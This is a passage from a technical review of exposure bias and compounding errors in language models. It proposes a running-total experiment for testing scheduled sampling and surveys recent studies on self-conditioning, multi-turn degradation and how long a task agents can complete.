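Zhang and colleagues made one of the few direct attempts to show that a gain came from reduced exposure bias. In their test, the new translation model gave 65% of the gold words a higher probability than the baseline did. But the model also scored 2.18 BLEU points higher on the same sentences, so most gold words would be expected to become more probable anyway. The test doesn't compare gold prefixes with model-written ones, and it counts a tiny increase the same as a large one.

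The count would have been more useful if it were split by position. The sentences average 28 words, and a method that reduces compounding error should raise the share more in the second half of a sentence than in the first. A constant 65% throughout would suggest a general improvement. A rising share would still need a control, because later words may be easier to improve.

### A decisive length test

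A good test must vary output length while holding the model, the training data and the difficulty of each position fixed. This is almost impossible with ordinary text, so it's best to start with an artificial task. Suppose the input is a list of digits and the output is their running total, keeping only the last digit. For the input 3, 4, 9, the output is 3, 7, 6. Every position is equally hard given the correct previous total. If the model writes 8 instead of 7 and then adds the 9, it gets 7 instead of 6, and every later total is off by one until the model corrects the error.

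This task also avoids mismatched targets, because the correct total depends only on the input and the gold target is still right after a mistake. If scheduled sampling can't reduce compounding error here, it is unlikely to do so in an essay, where the gold target is often wrong. Speech synthesis would be a natural second task, with automatic transcripts used to count word errors in short windows, as Lim and colleagues did.

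The experiment could run as follows:

1. Generate training and test outputs of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens, in equal numbers of tokens. Include every test length in training, so that no position is unfamiliar.
2. Train two model sizes with teacher forcing until the validation score levels off.
3. Continue from the same checkpoints with teacher forcing, target denoising, ordinary scheduled sampling and a position schedule, with equal computation for each.
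4. Match the share of input tokens that actually change between denoising and scheduled sampling. Add a uniform schedule that has the same average p as the position schedule in every training example.
5. Test every model with greedy decoding and plain sampling, and report beam search separately.

The main result should be the share of the baseline's errors that each method removes at each length. A second measure should compare gold and model-written prefixes directly. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) defines a suitable one for a student model and its teacher, using held-out responses longer than 100 tokens. As in Arora and colleagues' test, the total error up to position l on gold prefixes is the baseline for the total on the student's own prefixes:

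D(l) = E_own(l) − E_gold(l)

D(l) is a running total, so it can grow even when errors don't compound. If the model's own prefixes add a constant 0.01 to the distance at every token, D is 1 after 100 tokens and 10 after 1,000. The average per token, D(l)/l, stays at 0.01 in this example but rises when errors compound. In the artificial task, the error rate can replace the distance, and no teacher is needed. Inserting a wrong total and counting the tokens until the model returns to the correct one would measure r directly.

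| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A method removes the same share of errors at every length | General improvement |
| The share rises with length for scheduled sampling but not for denoising, and D(l)/l rises less steeply than before | Training on the model's own predictions reduces compounding error |
| The share rises equally for both | Any disturbance of the input is enough |
| The share rises more for the position schedule than for the uniform schedule with the same average p | It helps to place the replacements late |
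| The rise appears only in the smaller model | Larger models already recover well enough |

The number of training runs matters as much as the number of test examples. Suppose the speech test finds a difference between the gains on long and short outputs, and that this difference varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points at the usual 5% threshold, each method needs about

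n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.36/0.5)² ≈ 8

runs. The published studies of length report three runs at most, and often only one. Eight runs of a small model on an artificial task are cheap, so it makes sense to use them to choose the one or two methods worth testing on long speech or text.

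## Error accumulation in long outputs of current large language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models on a running-total task much like the artificial one proposed above. The results show whether errors still build up in models far larger than the translation systems discussed so far, though the study did not compare training methods.

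### A running sum over a hundred turns

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the user names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the total and reply with the new total. If the first three words stand for 12, −5 and 40, the correct replies are 12, 7 and 47. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out simple steps. The model's earlier replies stay in the conversation as a model-written prefix.

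Sinha and colleagues score each turn by the change from the previous total. The replies 12, 8 and 48 therefore contain one error, not two, because the last step correctly adds 40 to the wrong total. If this error rate rises during the conversation, the model must be making new mistakes and not just carrying an old one forward.

They tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. The error rate per turn rose as the conversation went on. A constant rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce the same drop.

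The decline could come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. This drop was smaller in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters had nearly perfect accuracy. But when the history contained errors, accuracy fell in these large models too, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It is strong evidence that errors compound in large models, because only the correctness of the earlier replies changed.

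Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier replies were wrong as when all were right. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step did not protect them from earlier errors in this way. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to reach the right answer instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The thinking models also did not refer back to their earlier replies when they reasoned, so the errors had little chance to affect them. If the second reason is the main one, thinking makes a model depend less on its own earlier output, much as the audio did for the speech network in the 2015 scheduled-sampling paper.

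They also tried remedies that need no training:

- **Self-checking prompts** told the model to recompute the earlier total before each new turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.
- **Majority voting** took the most common of many answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens as written-out reasoning would. It helped only slightly, perhaps because samples that share a faulty history tend to share its effects.
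- **A shorter context window** kept only the most recent turns. Accuracy improved as the window shrank.

The last remedy suits this task unusually well because the next step needs only the latest total. The early parts of a program or a legal argument are harder to drop.

Finally, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words in one message and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below is calculated assuming a constant rate of uncorrected errors.

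| Thinking model | Longest list | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

Without written reasoning, even the largest non-thinking models tested failed on lists of more than six words. All the models are from 2025, and the eighteenfold spread among them suggests that the limit on length depends more on the model than on generating text token by token.

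### Separating past errors from context length

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied word, or report a duplicate instead if the code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately in 20 runs on each of two machines.

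The counter was right in all 16,000 steps. When Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in every run on both machines. Earlier counting errors can't explain the first failure in each run, because there were none. Once the counter was wrong, it rarely recovered, and on one machine 63% of all lines had a wrong counter.

A second experiment tested the effect of a past error directly. Serval changed one of the model's replies so that its counter was 10 too high, and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong value. When each later message began with a reminder of the last correct value, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. When irrelevant text preceded every record, this repeated reminder prevented all counting errors, but neutral text of the same length did not. A single reminder after the first error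 was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, five never returned to the right count and four returned to it only temporarily.

A run with a planted error contains only that one error under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, since the model adds one correctly every time, but every later line is also wrong under Serval's rule. The difference matters for training because a model can learn to continue smoothly from its own mistakes without ever correcting them.

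Serval's results also show performance declining when there are no past errors. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Among steps with an error-free history, the rate rose from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385 on one machine and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. Self-conditioning can't explain that rise, though it rests on only five late errors on each machine. The task also gets harder, because duplicates 150 or 300 records apart can occur only late in the ledger.

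Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, made a similar separation for agents, models that act in several steps and receive feedback. They stopped Qwen3-8B a quarter of the way through simulated household tasks and added failed actions, with their error messages, to its history. They kept the household and the number of remaining actions the same. The table shows the resulting loss in success rate, in percentage points.

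| Turns added | Failed actions | Neutral text of equal length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

With three added turns, about two-thirds of the loss comes from the extra text and one-third from the errors in it. The results halfway through the tasks were similar. A simple comparison of finished runs greatly overstates the effect of the errors. Runs without failed actions succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for runs in which failures took up at least 40% of the text. Much of that gap presumably exists because hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs.

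### Conversations and wrong drafts

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message kept 95.1% of the original score, so rewording the instructions explained little of the drop. The models often answered before they had all the information and then held on to those answers. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

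Restating every piece in a final message helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the ordinary conversation, 76.6 with the restatement and 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message with no prior conversation. The gap of about 14 points between the last two scores must come from the earlier conversation, because the restatement gave the model all the information. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, kept the user's messages and removed only the model's replies. On 48 mathematics problems, leaving the replies in lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 89.6% to 68.8% and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 95.8% to 85.4%, which was not statistically significant. Removing replies also shortens the context, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors in them.

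Exposure bias does not explain all errors in multi-turn conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack the ability to solve the task. A model that answers a question before it is complete makes a poor decision on a prefix that contains no mistakes yet. The later harm from that answer is closer to compounding error.

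How much a model's earlier replies degrade its later ones can depend on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models over 36 turns, with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the history. It is one of the few studies to run this gold-prefix test turn by turn on current large language models. The correct history raised BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, for all nine models on every prompt. With light prompts, however, the two histories gave practically the same ROUGE-L scores. With an over-specified prompt, similarity to the correct replies stayed level when the history was correct, but fell within ten turns and never recovered when the history contained the models' own replies. A bare acknowledgement in one reply made another more likely in the next.

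Reasoning before answering doesn't always protect a model from wrong text in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution, usually from another model, and asked them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On 13 of the harder problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, Qwen3-32B's from 54.8% to 31.3%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.9% to 18.8%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

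Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with thinking and found no such effect. The kind of error probably explains the difference. Their histories contained only totals, which a thinking model can ignore and recompute. A full solution with a plausible mistake in the middle is harder to ignore, especially when the prompt asks the model to read it closely.

### The exponential-failure argument

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gave a talk in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". As Sinha and colleagues set it out, the argument is the survival formula from the discussion of compounding error, written as p^t for t steps that each succeed with probability p. But the same formula also gives the longest task, H, that a model completes with probability s:

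H = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99% accurate per step can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.9% accuracy the length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task about ten times longer. The argument from compounding errors therefore sets a limit for a given model, but it doesn't rule out better models passing that limit.

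The assumption of a constant error rate is wrong in both directions. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, raises the rate along the output, so errors accumulate faster than the assumption predicts. But many tokens hardly matter. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, found that about 30% of the tokens with a high loss under a teacher model showed little real divergence from the teacher, and many of these differed only in wording.

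Suppose that 5% of tokens are critical, the low end of Arbuzov and colleagues' estimate of the share that depends on distant context. A 10,000-token output then has 500 critical tokens. At an error rate of 0.1% per critical token, the model has a 61% chance of getting them all right, compared with 0.0045% if every token were critical. Having few critical tokens only delays the decline, since the chance falls to the same 0.0045% at 200,000 tokens.

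Language models can recover from some of their errors. In the agent study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 61.5% of the mathematics problems on which at least one of its tool calls had failed, compared with 90.9% of those on which none had. These errors were easy to notice, though, because the program returned an error message, which it would not do for a wrong number that looks right.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured silent errors over long tasks. They asked 19 models to edit documents from 52 professions and then reverse each edit, so that a perfect model would restore the original. Each edit took place in a new session, so errors could carry over only through the document. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after two edits, 71.5% after 20 and, in a longer run, 58.7% after 100. If the loss had continued at its initial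 rate, 56% would have remained after 20 edits and 5% after 100.

This slowdown could occur even if the model repaired no errors. If some documents are easier than others, the average falls more slowly than an exponential even when each document decays at its own constant rate. Single round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while in some other rounds the models restored the document almost perfectly. Preventing a few severe failures would therefore help more than removing many small errors.

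The length of tasks that agents complete has also grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, which made these estimates, published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from this update that the newest models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

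Going from five hours to forty at the same success rate would require an eightfold drop in fatal errors per hour of work. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that token-by-token generation has a fixed limit. But these are hours of human work, not tokens of output, and agents can run tests and try again. The estimates measure the errors that remain after these checks, so they provide little evidence of how well the model continues after an uncorrected mistake. Faisal also reports that the models still do worse than people on work that depends on judgement.

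### Training methods beyond 1,000 tokens

No published study appears to have tested whether scheduled sampling reduces compounding error in the language models people now use. Such a test would train a decoder-only model with the method and report its errors by position beyond 1,000 tokens. Recent work uses scheduled sampling for other purposes. *SMORE* (2026) applies it to simulations of physical systems, with training sequences of ten states, and Hasan and colleagues replace a single label in an encoder–decoder model. The closest evidence on text is the summarisation experiment with a limit of 1,500 tokens, which reported scores only for whole summaries.

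On-policy distillation has more evidence behind it. Liu, Lou and colleagues (*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, 2026) found that the teacher's predictions become less confident and less discriminating as the student's text gets longer. The teacher's correction is therefore weakest late in the output, where accumulated errors would matter most. They rewarded the student for choosing tokens after which the teacher is more confident. Across six mathematics and coding benchmarks, this raised a 7-billion-parameter student's score by 2.57 points more than ordinary on-policy distillation did. The gain reached 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with outputs of up to 39,000 tokens.

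One would expect less compounding error to produce a gain that grows with length. However, both students trained on their own text, so the comparison shows the value of a better teaching signal, not of on-policy training itself. The scores also measure only final answers, so they don't show where in the output the errors occurred.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* measures error by position for a student model trained by ordinary distillation. The gap between the student's total error on its own prefixes and its total error on gold prefixes widened as responses got longer. Because both errors are running totals, the gap would widen even if the difference per token stayed constant, so the result is clearer evidence of exposure bias than of compounding.

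On-policy distillation can also make long outputs worse. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), responses grew much longer during training, repeated themselves more, and hit the length limit more often. One student model's scores still improved modestly, while another's fell. Length limits can also distort measurements. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports an apparent gain of 11.7 points on AIME 2024 when a program took the last number in a short output as the answer. When the same model had to mark its final answer properly, the gain was 0.8 points.

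### Training compared with scale, reasoning, tools and context

A developer can reduce accumulated errors without training by changing what the model reads. Şenol tested three older models on 100-turn conversations that required tracking quantities such as a budget or stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions got no harder. Replacing the history with a correct summary kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary was shorter, contained none of the model's errors and supplied the right state, so the result doesn't show how much each of these differences helped. A program that knew the answers also wrote the summary, and most real systems have no such program.

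Removing mistakes from an agent's history can make its later output worse. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a plan, then let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. When a note named the mistake and gave the right value, 66% of the next few entries ended up correct, compared with 51% after a neutral note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value left the wrong value in the plan with no record of it, and lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%.

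Tools can provide the outside check a model needs to recover from errors, but access to them isn't enough. In the document-editing study, GPT 5.4 preserved 68.3% of the content after 20 edits with basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, and 71.5% without them. The tools made the context two to five times longer for the four models tested. Tools might help more where a program can test the result.

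Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families, which makes the effect of scale easier to isolate. Larger models completed more steps before their first error and performed better with long, correct histories, but their own mistakes still made further errors more likely. Scale seems mainly to lower the error rate e, with less effect on what happens after an error.

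The effects of reasoning and of training on the model's own output are much harder to separate. The Qwen3 thinking models that were unaffected by past errors had also gone through reinforcement learning, which trained them on their own complete outputs. A fair test would train two copies of a model to reason at equal length, one by teacher forcing on written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, and then insert errors into the earlier output of both. If only the second copy stayed accurate, training on its own output would be a better explanation than reasoning.

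Training can change how a model handles a conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on instructions revealed piece by piece from 44.7% to 71.7%. It used the model's own single-turn behaviour to supervise the answers and also trained the model to wait to answer until it had enough information. Some of the gain therefore comes from avoiding the first mistake rather than recovering from it.

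Wang and colleagues examined recovery more directly in agent experiments. They trained each model on its own attempts, with a reward for solving the task, in six combinations of model and task. Among runs with at least one failed action, the success rate rose in four combinations and fell in two. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 8.2% to 21.0% on the household tasks but fell from 49.3% to 26.2% on mathematics with code. Adding a separate reward for actions that worked raised the rates after training to 52.4% and 53.6%, respectively. However, training also changes which runs contain errors. If a model stops making mistakes on easy problems, the runs that still contain mistakes will be on hard ones, and their success rate can fall even if the model has become better at recovering.
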